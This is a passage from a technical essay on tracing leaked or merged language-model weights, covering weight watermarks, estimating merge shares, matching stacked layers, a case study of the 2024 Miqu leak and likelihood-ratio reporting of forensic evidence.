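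These success rates are less impressive than they look for tracing a leak. Chen and colleagues counted a mark as successful if it made the model's answers significantly more similar to the target text, even if the model did not reproduce the text exactly. If two customers' IDs differ by one character, a similar answer may not show which customer's copy leaked.

A developer that still has its original weights can use a simpler mark. Northmoor could add a different secret random pattern to each customer's copy, changing the weights by about 1% of their typical size. If 4-bit rounding has a typical error of 0.08 standard deviations, a projection test on 500,000 weights from a 4-bit copy would give the right pattern a score of about 88 times the test's typical error. With 200 customers, the chance that any wrong pattern would reach even 5.5 times that error is about 4 in a million. Northmoor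 would first have to check that the changes did not make the model worse.

The developer should deposit its keys, triggers or patterns with a third party before a leak. Otherwise, a customer could argue that the developer chose the mark afterwards to fit the file. Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to fingerprints based on a model's ordinary behaviour, because anyone who can query the model can find prompts that produce distinctive answers and claim to own the model.

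A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a matching one. Conversion may have damaged it, the analyst may have used the wrong template, or someone may have removed it deliberately. Published attacks show that some marks can be removed. Even a perfect match identifies only the copy that leaked, not the person who leaked it. If Northmoor finds the pattern it planted in one haulage company's copy, the leaker could be an employee, a contractor or someone who broke into the company's server.

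## Merged files: finding the parents and their shares

People sometimes merge a leaked model with others before they pass it on, as they did with Miqu. The merged file has several parents, and ordinary similarity scores hardly show how much each contributed. In the direct comparison by Tang and colleagues, EvoLLM-JP-7B scored around 0.999 against each of its three parents, a score that a light fine-tune of a single model could also produce.

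### How merges combine weights

Most people merge models with mergekit, a free program. According to *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), it had already helped people merge thousands of models by then. Its simplest method averages the corresponding weights of the parents:

W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …

Here W₁ and W₂ are the same tensor in two parents, and the shares α₁ and α₂ add up to 1.

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, blends two parents along an arc instead of a straight line:

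W = [sin((1 − t)θ) W₁ + sin(tθ) W₂] / sin θ

In this formula, θ is the angle between the two lists of weights and *t* is the second parent's share. When the parents are fine-tunes of the same base, the angle is so small that slerp gives almost the same result as averaging. At a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a *t* of 0.5, the formula multiplies each parent's weights by 0.501 instead of 0.5.

Task arithmetic starts from the common base B and adds part of each parent's change:

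W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

This is also a weighted sum of models. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) rearranges the formula to show that the base's share is 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. If the parents' shares are 0.5 and 0.3, the base's share is 0.2.

TIES first drops each parent's smallest changes. For each weight, it then determines whether the remaining changes mostly raise or lower the value, and averages only the changes in that direction. If one parent raised a weight by 0.006 and the other lowered it by 0.002, a plain average would raise it by 0.002, but TIES leaves out the second parent's change and raises the weight by 0.006.

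DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a density of 0.6, it keeps 60% of the changes and divides them by 0.6, so a change of 0.006 becomes either 0.010 or 0. mergekit's `dare_ties` method combines this with TIES's choice of direction.

Stacking copies whole layers. For example, layers 0 to 23 of one 32-layer model followed by layers 8 to 31 of another make a 48-layer model.

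| Method | What remains of a parent | Can a weighted fit recover its share? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging and slerp | A fraction of every weight | Yes |
| Task arithmetic | A fraction of every change from the base | Yes, if the base is a candidate |
| TIES | Mostly the larger changes, some at more than the nominal share | Approximately |
| DARE | A random selection of changes, enlarged | Yes, on average |
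| Stacking | Complete layers, unchanged but renumbered | No, the analyst has to match the layers |

### Recovering the shares from sampled weights

modelDNA, the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, can estimate the shares from the same small samples that it uses to compare models. Because the samples come from the same places in every model, each sampled weight of a merge is nearly the same mixture of the parents' sampled weights:

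y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

The samples from the merge are y, and those from the candidate parents are x₁ and x₂. The tool looks for the parents' shares that best fit about 500,000 samples.

Parents with a common base are hard to tell apart because their weights are almost identical. The table shows four weights, in thousandths, from a base model, two fine-tunes (A and B), and a merge with shares of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

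| Base | Parent A | Parent B | Merge | A − base | B − base | Merge − base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 41 | 41.7 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| −25 | −24 | −26 | −24.6 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 59 | 61 | 59.6 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| −10 | −10 | −8 | −9.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |

A merge with the shares swapped would still have a cosine similarity above 0.9998 to this one. Bin Adil and Aamir report that ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such a mixture, produces noise when applied to the raw weights.

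Their solution is to make the shares add up to 1. The base's share is then whatever the other shares leave over, and the equation becomes:

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

The base, x₀, cancels out of both sides, which leaves only the changes. These usually point in unrelated directions when the fine-tunes had separate training. In the table they are exactly at right angles, so the analyst can calculate each share separately with the formula from the projection test for closely related versions:

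A: (2 × 1.7 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6) / (4 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 4.2 / 6 = 0.7

B: (1 × 1.7 − 1 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 2.1 / 7 = 0.3

The two shares add up to 1, so the base has a share of 0.

The constraint may matter less than Bin Adil and Aamir suggest. By the standard regression formulas, random errors in the samples disturb the split between two parents almost equally with or without it. Its main benefit is probably that the program no longer has to compute small differences between large, nearly equal numbers. It doesn't help with two candidates that changed in nearly the same way, and modelDNA warns when the correlation between their changes exceeds 0.95.

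An analyst who doesn't know which candidate is the base can use a method by Li and colleagues that compares the directions between related models. It identified the base in 15 of 16 language model families, and in all 16 when it compared only the strongest directions of change. The analyst should leave the suspected merge out of this comparison, because the parents of a two-model average lie in opposite directions from it, which could make the merge look like the base.

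modelDNA tests whether a file is a merge by measuring how much of the error left by the best single candidate disappears when it uses a mixture instead. A close fit alone doesn't prove a merge, because adding a second candidate nearly always improves the fit a little. The fraction of error removed is close to 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge with later fine-tuning, and about 0.25 for an unmerged sibling of one candidate. The tool reports a merge only if this fraction is at least 0.30.

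### Three tests on models with known histories

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models whose makers had published how they made them.

NeuralPipe-7B is a slerp merge of two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B. mlabonne's *NeuralPipe-7B* on Hugging Face gives the second parent's share at five evenly spaced points across the 32 layers. The shares are 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for the attention tensors, and 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the feed-forward tensors. For all other tensors, the share is 0.5 throughout. The first layer therefore takes its attention tensors from the first parent and its feed-forward tensors from the second.

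modelDNA fitted every layer separately and recovered both curves. The correlation with the published values was 0.999 for attention, with a largest error of 0.048, and 0.970 for the feed-forward tensors. The feed-forward fit went wrong only in the first layer, where the two parents are so similar that almost any share fits. A separate fit on the norm and bias tensors did not follow either curve, which is correct because the recipe gives them a constant share.

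The tool also fitted a single pair of shares, 0.644 and 0.356, to the whole model, which removed 78% of the error. But both published curves average 0.5, so these figures do not describe the recipe well. The layers with the largest differences between the parents probably dominated the fit. An analyst should look at the shares by layer before quoting one figure for a whole model.

Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes with `dare_ties`. mlabonne's *Monarch-7B* lists their shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values, and −0.01 for the base. However, the estimated mixture removed only 21.9% of the fitting error, and the tool labelled the result ambiguous instead of reporting a merge.

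The figure was low for two reasons. At a density of 0.6, DARE's random dropping adds noise about 0.8 times as large as the changes. Two of the parents had also changed in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.987, so including both explained little more than including one. A correlation that high makes the error in the estimated shares about six times as large, but with half a million samples the error is still small.

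The Monarch result is weaker evidence about TIES. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that TIES affects the quality of the fit but not the fitted shares. Their reasoning holds for DARE, which drops changes at random, but TIES selects changes by size and direction. Changes in parents as similar as Monarch's rarely have opposite directions, so a TIES merge of less similar models could produce larger errors.

In the third test, modelDNA attributed AlphaMonarch-7B entirely to Monarch-7B, with a share of 1.000. Bin Adil and Aamir call Monarch the immediate ancestor, but mlabonne, in *AlphaMonarch-7B*, names NeuralMonarch-7B as the direct parent. A share of 1.000 means that the other candidates add nothing to the fit, but it doesn't show that the best candidate is the direct parent.

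In all three tests, Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool the candidates. Its ordinary scan flags a likely merge only when a file matches models from two different families. The scan identified AlphaMonarch's family but did not flag a merge, because all the model's ancestors are fine-tunes of Mistral. People normally average models that share a base, so the scan will miss most such merges, and the analyst has to suspect a merge and supply the candidates.

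### When the leaked parent is secret

Suppose somebody merges Northmoor's leaked model with a public fine-tune of the same Llama model, in shares of 0.6 and 0.4. An investigator has Llama and the public fine-tune but not Northmoor's model. If the two fine-tunes changed Llama's weights in unrelated directions, the fit will give 0.4 to the public fine-tune and 0.6 to Llama. The file will look like a weakened version of the public fine-tune, and the only sign of Northmoor's model will be some unexplained error.

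If the two fine-tunes' changes partly overlap, the public model's share will also be too high. With a cosine similarity of 0.2 between equally large changes, it would rise from 0.4 to 0.52. Such overlap also explains the share that AlphaMonarch's grandparent received when Monarch was missing from the candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that shares fitted to an incomplete list of candidates describe ancestry, not the merge recipe.

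The investigator can still preserve evidence by subtracting the fitted contributions of Llama and the public model. If the changes are unrelated, the remainder is 0.6 times Northmoor's change. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* describes a similar correction as a way to rebuild one parent from a merge. If Northmoor later supplies its model, the investigator can compare its change with the remainder using cosine similarity, which depends only on direction and so doesn't require knowing the factor of 0.6.

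Without Northmoor's model, the investigator can't tell whether the remainder came from a missing parent or from fine-tuning after the merge. But Northmoor can add its own model to the candidates and recover the 0.6 directly.

### Merges that somebody then quantizes

Quantizing a merge adds rounding errors, which mostly average out in the estimated shares but remain in the measure of fit. The next table gives estimates from 500,000 samples for an equal merge of two parents that each differ from the base by 2%, in unrelated directions.

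| Format | Rounding error | Typical error in a share | Error removed by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.5% | 0.0004 | 67% |
| Q6_K | 2% | 0.0014 | 18% |
| Q5_K | 4% | 0.003 | 6% |
| Q4_K_M | 6% | 0.0045 | 2% |
| 2-bit | 34% | 0.024 | 0.1% |

At 4 bits, the analyst could measure each share to within about 0.01, but the mixture would remove far too little error to reach modelDNA's 30% threshold. The last column measures error by its length. Using the squared length instead could double some of the figures and put the Q6_K file just over the threshold, but the 5-bit and 4-bit files would still fall short.

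For a heavily quantized merge, a better test is whether each share is clearly different from zero. Even a share of 0.05 would be about 11 times the typical error at 4 bits. A share that small could also come from overlap with a related model missing from the candidates, so the analyst should check what shares known siblings receive.

These figures are calculated, and Bin Adil and Aamir report no test on a quantized merge. Such a test would be easy to run, because NeuralPipe's recipe is public and mlabonne links to GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies of the model. If the method works at 4 bits, the GGUF copy should produce the same two curves as the original.

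The estimates assume that rounding errors are unrelated to the parents' changes. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a case where this assumption fails completely. Its method teaches a quantized model new facts through changes too small to move any weight out of its rounding interval. A model that merged the changes from two separate sets of texts could recall 86.6% of the facts. Quantizing the merged model again gave exactly the same codes as the original release, so a quantized copy contains no trace of either set of changes.

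### Matching the layers of a stacked merge

modelDNA doesn't try to decompose merges that change the number of layers. It returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and reported the difference in layer count. An analyst should read such a verdict as a failed comparison and not as evidence that the models are unrelated.

Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B is an expanded model based on Mistral 7B. GhostSpec, the method by Wang and colleagues that can compare models of different depths, scored it at 0.976 against Mistral, the same score as an ordinary fine-tune. This is enough to identify the family but doesn't show where each layer came from.

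If the models have the same width, the analyst can compare every layer of the suspect file with every layer of each candidate. A 48-layer file and a 32-layer candidate require 1,536 comparisons for each type of tensor. Even at 4 bits, a copied layer should stand out from unrelated ones. If several fine-tunes of one base match the same layer, the projection test can help the analyst choose between them. Some stacked merges use a layer twice, so two nearly identical layers in one file can reveal stacking even without a reference model.

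Pruning and other changes of width require a different method. Zhu and colleagues adapted their second test, which pairs up the hidden units of two models, to compare individual layers. They compared every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by pruning the larger model. They counted a p-value below 0.0001 as a match, so chance alone should produce about 0.09 matches across the 896 pairs of layers.

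The test matched all 28 layers of the smaller model to layers of the larger one, in the original order. The larger model's four unmatched layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta had evidently removed every sixth layer from layer 11 onwards. For Llama 3.2 1B, the test matched 13 of 16 layers. After the first six, the matches came from layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the larger model. If this pattern continued, the three unmatched layers would come from layers 24, 27 and 30, but the test did not confirm this. Although these models are not merges, finding the source of a layer in a merged model is the same problem.

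Zhu and colleagues also examined StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which combines parts of Mistral 7B with layers of a different design. Here they applied their first test, which compares row order, to individual tensors. The table gives the results for the embeddings and the first layer.

| Tensor | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Attention key | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention value | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
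| Attention output | 0.010 |
| Feed-forward gate | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward up | 0.72 |
| Feed-forward down | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The feed-forward result is puzzling, because someone who copied the down projection would normally also copy the gate and up projections that supply its input. The standard version of the test uses only the up projection, so it would have found no connection in this layer. An analyst who suspects that a model contains borrowed parts therefore has reason to test every type of tensor.

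### From "derived from" to "contains part of"

An analyst can say that a fine-tune of Northmoor's model derives from that model, but can accurately say of a merge that it contains part of the model, giving an estimated share or a list of layers. If all the parents are fine-tunes of Llama, the merge as a whole still derives from Llama.

A parent's share in a merge doesn't determine how much it contributes to the merged model's abilities. A parent with a share of 0.3 could provide most of the model's skill at mathematics or almost none of it. Parents with equal shares can also influence the weights unequally. If fine-tuning changed one parent by 2% and the other by 10%, an equal merge contains five times as much change from the second.

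The share also doesn't show whether whoever made the merge ever had Northmoor's original. They could have used a rebuilt 4-bit copy or an earlier merge that already contained the model. For example, an equal merge of an unrelated fine-tune and a model with a Northmoor share of 0.6 would have a Northmoor share of 0.3. A planted mark could show which customer's copy went into the merge, but only if it survived the averaging.

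### What configuration files and model cards reveal

A merged model's weights sometimes come with the recipe. According to its documentation, mergekit takes its instructions from a short text file and generates a basic model card for the result. The text file names the parents, the method and the shares. The repository for mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* includes such a file, `mergekit_config.yml`, next to the weights. An analyst with the complete folder can read the recipe there and check it with a fit.

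A configuration file may also let an analyst repeat the merge exactly. Monarch's file lists a density for each parent, 0.65 for the first and 0.6 for the others, and a random seed of 0. DARE chooses at random which changes to drop, so the analyst needs the seed to drop the same ones. The analyst also needs the exact parents and probably the same version of mergekit.

Generated cards can reveal where a merge ran. The card for Yukendiran's *Liceron-SecOps-Model* gives the base model as a folder path beginning with `/kaggle/input/models/qwen-lm/qwen2.5`. The path identifies the base as a Qwen2.5 model and suggests that the merge ran on Kaggle, a site that lets people run code online.

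Converting the merge to GGUF removes much of this information. The header may still name the parents, but llama.cpp's conversion script does not copy the merge configuration file, so the shares are normally missing.

Even a complete recipe doesn't identify the person who used it. For example, superlazycoder published *NeuralPipe-7B-slerp*, a merge of the same two parents that mlabonne had used. The repository's history shows that a bot, not the uploader, added the base-model field to the card.

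## A worked case: the Miqu leak of 2024

On about 28 January 2024, an account called miqudev uploaded miqu-1-70b, a language model of unstated origin, to Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day, and people soon noticed that the model did unusually well on benchmarks. Miqu is the best-documented leak of a model that appeared only in quantized form. Outsiders had three quantized files, a short model card and the published weights of other models to compare them with.

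### The files and the model card

miqudev's repository, *miqu-1-70b*, holds GGUF files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, labelled Q2_K, Q4_K_M and Q5_K_M. The model has about 69 billion weights, so these sizes work out at 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight, which fits the labels. miqudev did not post a 16-bit version, which would take up about 138 GB.

The model card, *miqu 70b*, names no developer. In it, miqudev gave the prompt format as Mistral's and warned users not to change the settings for RoPE, the rotation that represents token positions, explaining that the model used a high frequency base and had been trained on contexts of 32,000 tokens.

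A wrong frequency base makes a model's answers worse, so an analyst can check this header field by running the model with several values. In *Miqu 1 70b*, Nexesenex did this with the 2-bit file and a 2-bit copy of CodeLlama 70B, which Meta released at almost the same time. CodeLlama was an obvious candidate for the source because it also had a stated base of 1,000,000, whereas Llama 2 models normally have 10,000. The table gives each model's perplexity on 512-token passages (lower is better).

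| Frequency base | Miqu | CodeLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4.65 | 9.79 |
| 500,000 | 4.66 | 8.58 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 | 7.11 |
| 50,000 | 4.88 | 6.82 |
| 10,000 | 5.34 | 6.57 |

Miqu did best at its stated value, so that value was probably correct, although 500,000 worked almost as well. CodeLlama did best at 10,000, which suggests its stated value was wrong.

The perplexity gap between Miqu and CodeLlama widened on longer passages. When Nexesenex increased the passage length from 4,096 to 6,144 tokens, Miqu's perplexity fell from 3.86 to 3.69 and CodeLlama's rose from 5.6 to 154. Llama 2's context length is 4,096 tokens. Somebody had trained Miqu to handle longer texts, so it was unlikely to be a plain copy of Llama 2 70B with an edited header.

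### Whether the leaker had the 16-bit weights

Nexesenex thought miqudev had most probably made the 2-bit file from 16-bit weights. If so, miqudev had a more precise copy than any of the three posted. Alternatively, miqudev may have had only the 5-bit file and made the smaller ones from it.

The public files should be enough to show whether miqudev made the 4-bit file from the 5-bit one or made both from 16-bit weights. Most of the large tensors are in Q5_K in the largest file and Q4_K in the middle one, and both formats divide the weights into the same blocks of 32. If the 4-bit file came from the 5-bit one, any two weights with the same 5-bit code in a block had the same value when they were rounded again, so they must also have the same 4-bit code. If both files came from 16-bit weights, the two original values were slightly different and sometimes rounded to different 4-bit codes. Given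 the typical step sizes, about one such pair in six should have different 4-bit codes.

With tens of billions of weights, this test would give completely different results under the two explanations. Like the other tests based on rounding, it needs to be tried on files with a known history.

### What pointed to Mistral

The first clues to the developer were the model's name and behaviour. VentureBeat quotes the machine learning scientist Maxime Labonne, who asked whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Second State's *miqu 1 70b* (2024) reproduces a post by a user who found that Miqu came just behind Mistral Medium, then one of Mistral's commercial models, on the conversation test MT-Bench. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes other early tests in which Miqu sometimes beat Mistral Medium.

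None of these clues was strong evidence. Anyone can choose a suggestive name, other developers can train a model on Mistral's prompt format, and two models can have similar benchmark scores without being related. The clues were still useful because they gave people a specific company to ask.

On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version" of an old model. He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers, and had finished training it on the day it released its 7B model. Mensch also proposed an edit, titled "Might consider attribution", to miqudev's model card. According to The Decoder, Mistral did not appear to be planning to have the files removed.

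### Rebuilding the model at 16 bits

Other users wanted a version that standard software could load, train and merge. 152334H made one from the 5-bit file and explained the steps in *Conversion to pytorch*, a discussion started by alpindale. 152334H first expanded the file to F16 using llama.cpp's quantizer with requantization allowed. A modified conversion script then listed the tensors, and another script wrote them out for PyTorch. 152334H warned that the procedure assumed the tensor shapes of Llama 2 70B.

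alpindale, who had published an earlier conversion, thanked 152334H for the fix. As 152334H described it, the tensors in alpindale's version were more wrongly arranged. This matters because the only published statistical test of Miqu's ancestry seems to have used a file from alpindale's repository.

### The comparison with Llama 2 70B

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu with Llama 2 70B, using their test of whether two models' hidden units are in the same order. The p-value was at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could represent at full precision. Two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1 70B and the financial model Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539, which are typical of unrelated models.

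A p-value this small leaves no real doubt that Miqu and Llama 2 70B have a common origin, but it doesn't show how similar they are. Each of the 80 layers has 28,672 hidden units. The test's formula gives a p-value at the limit for a rank correlation of about 0.22 in a single layer. That is roughly the correlation an analyst would find if 22% of the units paired with their true counterparts and the rest paired at random. A light fine-tune and a model trained on hundreds of billions of further tokens can therefore get the same p-value.

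Direct cosine similarity would better show how much Mistral changed the weights. If Mistral trained Miqu about as heavily as Meta trained the 7-billion-weight CodeLlama, the score might be close to the 0.53 that Tang and colleagues measured for that model. Quantizing Miqu to 5 bits would lower the score by only about 0.1%.

### Whether a conversion error could have affected the result

Zhu and colleagues list the copy they tested as miqu-1-70b-pytorch, which is also the name of alpindale's repository. The main weights file there (alpindale, *miqu-1-70b-pytorch / pytorch_model.bin*) is 41.4 GB, the same size as miqudev's 4-bit file and less than a third of what 16-bit weights would need. In a note in *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*, alpindale confirms that the main version is 4-bit. Another version in the repository is 48.8 GB, the same size as miqudev's 5-bit file.

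The researchers may therefore have started from a repackaged quantized file rather than a 16-bit rebuild. If so, someone would have had to expand the quantized codes before running the test, which compares rows of ordinary numbers. The repository may also have held a different file when the researchers downloaded from it.

The arrangement error is unlikely to matter in either case. Conversions between GGUF and PyTorch reorder the rows of the query and key tensors, so these are the tensors a faulty script would most likely get wrong. The test doesn't use them. According to Ahmed's code notes in *LLM Model Tracing*, it compares only the up projections of the feed-forward layers, which keep their row order during conversion.

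A worse error could also have affected those tensors. An up projection in a model of this size has 28,672 rows of 8,192 numbers. If a script had swapped the two dimensions without moving the numbers, each new row would have contained three and a half old rows, and almost nothing would have matched Llama 2. The test would then have failed to run or given a non-significant p-value. Its guarantee against false alarms holds however the suspect file was altered, so the only risk from a conversion error was that it would hide a real relationship.

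### What the weights established and what they did not

Dates have to establish which model was derived from the other, because the p-value doesn't show which came first. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and described training it from scratch, while Mensch said Miqu's training ended the day Mistral 7B was released, in September.

The leaked weights could not be used to trace the model to Mistral. The company's public models at the time were Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which did not come from Llama 2 70B, so comparing the leaked weights with them should have found no relationship. The table groups the claims by the evidence behind them.

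| Claim | Main evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Miqu is more than a plain copy of Llama 2 70B | Frequency base and performance on long texts | Anyone with the files |
| Miqu and Llama 2 70B have a common origin | The p-value | Anyone with both models |
| Llama 2 70B is the parent | Release dates and Mensch's statement | Anyone, apart from the date of Miqu's training |
| Mistral trained Miqu | Mensch's statement, with weak support from behaviour | Mistral, or someone to whom it shows the original |
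| The leaked copy had a watermark | Mensch's statement | Mistral |
| A customer's employee leaked it | Mensch's statement | Mistral and the customer |

There are good reasons to believe Mensch's statement about who developed the model. Mistral had the original and could compare it with the leaked file. The statement also disclosed that Mistral had built an early product on a competitor's model, and the company had little reason to invent that. More than a year later, Zhu and colleagues independently confirmed the part about Llama 2, although their result provides no evidence about who leaked the file.

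Without the developer's statement, a careful outsider could have concluded that Miqu was a heavily trained descendant of Llama 2 70B that used Mistral's prompt format and performed about as well as Mistral Medium. Investigators of many other leaks would have less to work with, since Miqu's parent model was public and its developer came forward within three days.

### A 2-bit file with a longer history

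Nexesenex made smaller files from miqudev's 5-bit one by expanding it to Q8_0 and then quantizing it again. The name of one 2-bit file ends in "Requant-b2035-iMat-c32_ch400-Q2_K", which means it was requantized with llama.cpp release 2035 and an importance matrix from 400 32-token pieces of text. Renaming the file removes most of this record, because the header would show little of it: llama.cpp replaces the old file type and did not yet write importance-matrix keys in early 2024.

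Output quality doesn't reveal the extra steps either. On 512-token passages, the remade 2-bit file had a better perplexity (4.22) than miqudev's own 2-bit file (4.31), even though its weights had been rounded three times, once by miqudev and twice by Nexesenex. The importance matrix is the likely reason. Its sample text came from the training part of WikiText, which also supplied the test passages, so the comparison probably favours the remade file.

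The remade file's ancestry should still be identifiable from its weights. By the earlier estimates, those weights would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to Miqu's original weights, and the row-order test against Llama 2 70B should work as before. Detecting the 5-bit and 8-bit stages is much harder, because together they raise the typical rounding error by less than 1%. A trigger mark might also fail at 2 bits.

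Repeating the conversion could provide better evidence of the file's route. An analyst without Nexesenex's importance matrix could still try to reproduce the token embeddings and the output tensor, which don't depend on it. If the same steps reproduced both exactly from the 5-bit file but not from another copy, the remade file must have come through the 5-bit one.

Some of Nexesenex's later files use less than 2 bits per weight. One had a perplexity of 6.76 and scored 78% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 87% for the remade 2-bit file. Attribution tests that depend on exact answers would become unreliable first. A direct comparison of the weights can tolerate much more error, since unrelated tensors score close to zero.

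### Stacked merges

Many merges started from 152334H's 16-bit rebuild. F16 is precise enough to preserve the spacing of 5-bit values, so the rebuild should still contain the grids of a Q5_K_M file. A merge that copies whole layers at the same precision should also preserve the grids.

wolfram, in *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, describes a stack of 137 layers that alternates between Miqu and lzlv_70b, another descendant of Llama 2 70B. The published recipe takes 76 layers from Miqu and 61 from lzlv. It uses every Miqu layer once except layers 16, 32, 48 and 64, counting from 0.

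An analyst who compared layers by number would find few matches after the first 16, because the merge renumbers the rest. Comparing each layer of the merge with every layer of both parents should recover the recipe. Llama 2 is a poor reference here because both parents descend from it. In a 16-bit copy of the merge, the 5-bit grids should appear only in the layers from Miqu, which would distinguish the two parents' layers even without reference models. The 3-bit and 4-bit GGUF versions would hide most of this pattern.

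wolfram, in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, stacks Miqu with itself. The recipe joins layers 0 to 39, 20 to 59 and 40 to 79, so the resulting 120 layers include 40 duplicates, each 20 places after its first appearance. An analyst could discover this from the file alone. If somebody quantized the stack without an importance matrix, both copies of a tensor should even have identical codes wherever the recipe gives them the same quantization type. An importance matrix would probably make them differ, since the two copies process different activations.

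Missing quantization grids could also reveal a second leak. Suppose somebody posted a 16-bit Miqu and claimed that it was the original. If its weights closely matched the leaked files but had no grids, that would suggest a higher-precision source than miqudev's 5-bit file. The analyst would first have to rule out added noise or further training, which can also erase a grid.

### Midnight-Miqu

According to PromptLayer's *midnight miqu 70b v10*, Midnight-Miqu 1.0 is a slerp merge that keeps Miqu's first and last layers and mixes the middle ones with Midnight Rose, a creative-writing model. The end layers should match Miqu almost exactly and may still have 5-bit quantization grids. Mixing should have destroyed the grids in the middle layers, but a fit with both parents as candidates should recover each parent's share.

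Miqu's long training could make this fit less accurate. Slerp is close to averaging only when the parents are very similar. If Miqu and Midnight Rose had a cosine similarity of 0.53, an equal slerp would multiply each parent's weights by 0.57 instead of 0.5, and the two shares would add up to 1.14, whereas modelDNA assumes they add up to 1. An analyst could drop this assumption here, because parents that differ so much are easy to tell apart without it.

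Version 1.5 of Midnight Miqu merges version 1.0 with Tess-70B-v1.6, according to Featherless AI's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 Safetensorsfix* (2024). The merge method is a form of DARE, so a fit should still detect Miqu's contribution if the analyst includes Tess among the candidates. If Tess itself descended from Miqu, the analyst could not easily tell how much of that contribution came through each parent.

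### The watermark and the leaker

In his statement, Mensch mentions the watermark in a single word and doesn't explain whether it was in the weights or in the model's responses, whether each customer had a different one, or whether Mistral used it to find the source. VentureBeat and The Decoder add no details and don't name the employee or the customer.

Mistral identified the type of leaker within about three days, which is consistent with each customer's copy carrying its own mark. But the company had given the model to only a few customers, and it may have sent the quantized version to just one of them. The employee or the customer could also have confessed.

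Outsiders can't check whether the mark survived in the copies. If Mistral put it in the weights, much of it probably remains in miquliz-120b, which has 76 of Miqu's 80 layers intact. Mistral would have to put those layers back in their original order before reading the mark. In Midnight-Miqu, the mark would be weaker wherever the merge mixed in another model. The miqudev account doesn't reliably identify the employee, since whoever uploaded the files could have received them from someone else.

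## Stating how much confidence a degraded copy supports

Comparing a leaked file with known models gives an analyst scores, such as a cosine similarity of 0.992 or a match on nine of ten triggers. To use a score as evidence, the analyst needs to know how often it would occur under each competing explanation. Forensic scientists have the same problem with fibres, glass and DNA, and their methods also suit model weights.

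### Likelihood ratios

For a suspect file and a reference model, there are three main explanations:

- **Same weights:** the file is a conversion of the reference model, with no further training.
- **Same family:** the two models share an ancestor, but somebody trained at least one of them further.
- **Independent:** the two models started from separate random weights.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. In an example from the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*, the fibres found give 50 times more support to an activity having taken place in the living room than in the bedroom. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to introduce this approach in nearly sixty laboratories. In England and Wales, the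 Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) makes a calculated ratio the preferred way to express the strength of evidence.

Suppose an analyst uses an activation-based method to compare Northmoor's leaked 4-bit file with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To interpret the score, the analyst takes 300 pairs of models with known histories, converts one model in each pair to Q4_K_M, and runs the same test on each pair. The results in the table are invented.

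| Score | Same weights (100 pairs) | Same family (100 pairs) | Independent (100 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 18 | 22 | 2 |
| Below 0.80 | 2 | 8 | 98 |

If the Northmoor file scores 0.85, the likelihood ratio for "same family" against "independent" is 22/2, or 11. For "same weights" against "same family", it is 18/22, or about 0.8. The score is therefore useful evidence of a connection but does little to show whether the file is a plain copy or a fine-tune.

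No independent pair scored as high as 0.93, so if the file gets that score, the analyst would have to divide by zero. But 100 tests cannot rule out such a score for an independent pair. PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, recommended in 2016 that experts use the upper 95% confidence limit for error rates. For zero errors in 100 tests, that limit is about 3%, so the ratio for "same family" becomes 70/3, or about 23.

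The probability that an explanation is true depends on both the likelihood ratio and the other evidence. To get the odds after the test, the reader multiplies the odds before it by the ratio. With even odds beforehand, a ratio of 23 gives a probability of 96%. If the probability of a connection was only 1% beforehand, the same ratio raises it to 19%. Forensic scientists use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for confusing the likelihood ratio with the probability that an explanation is true.

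### Choosing the background

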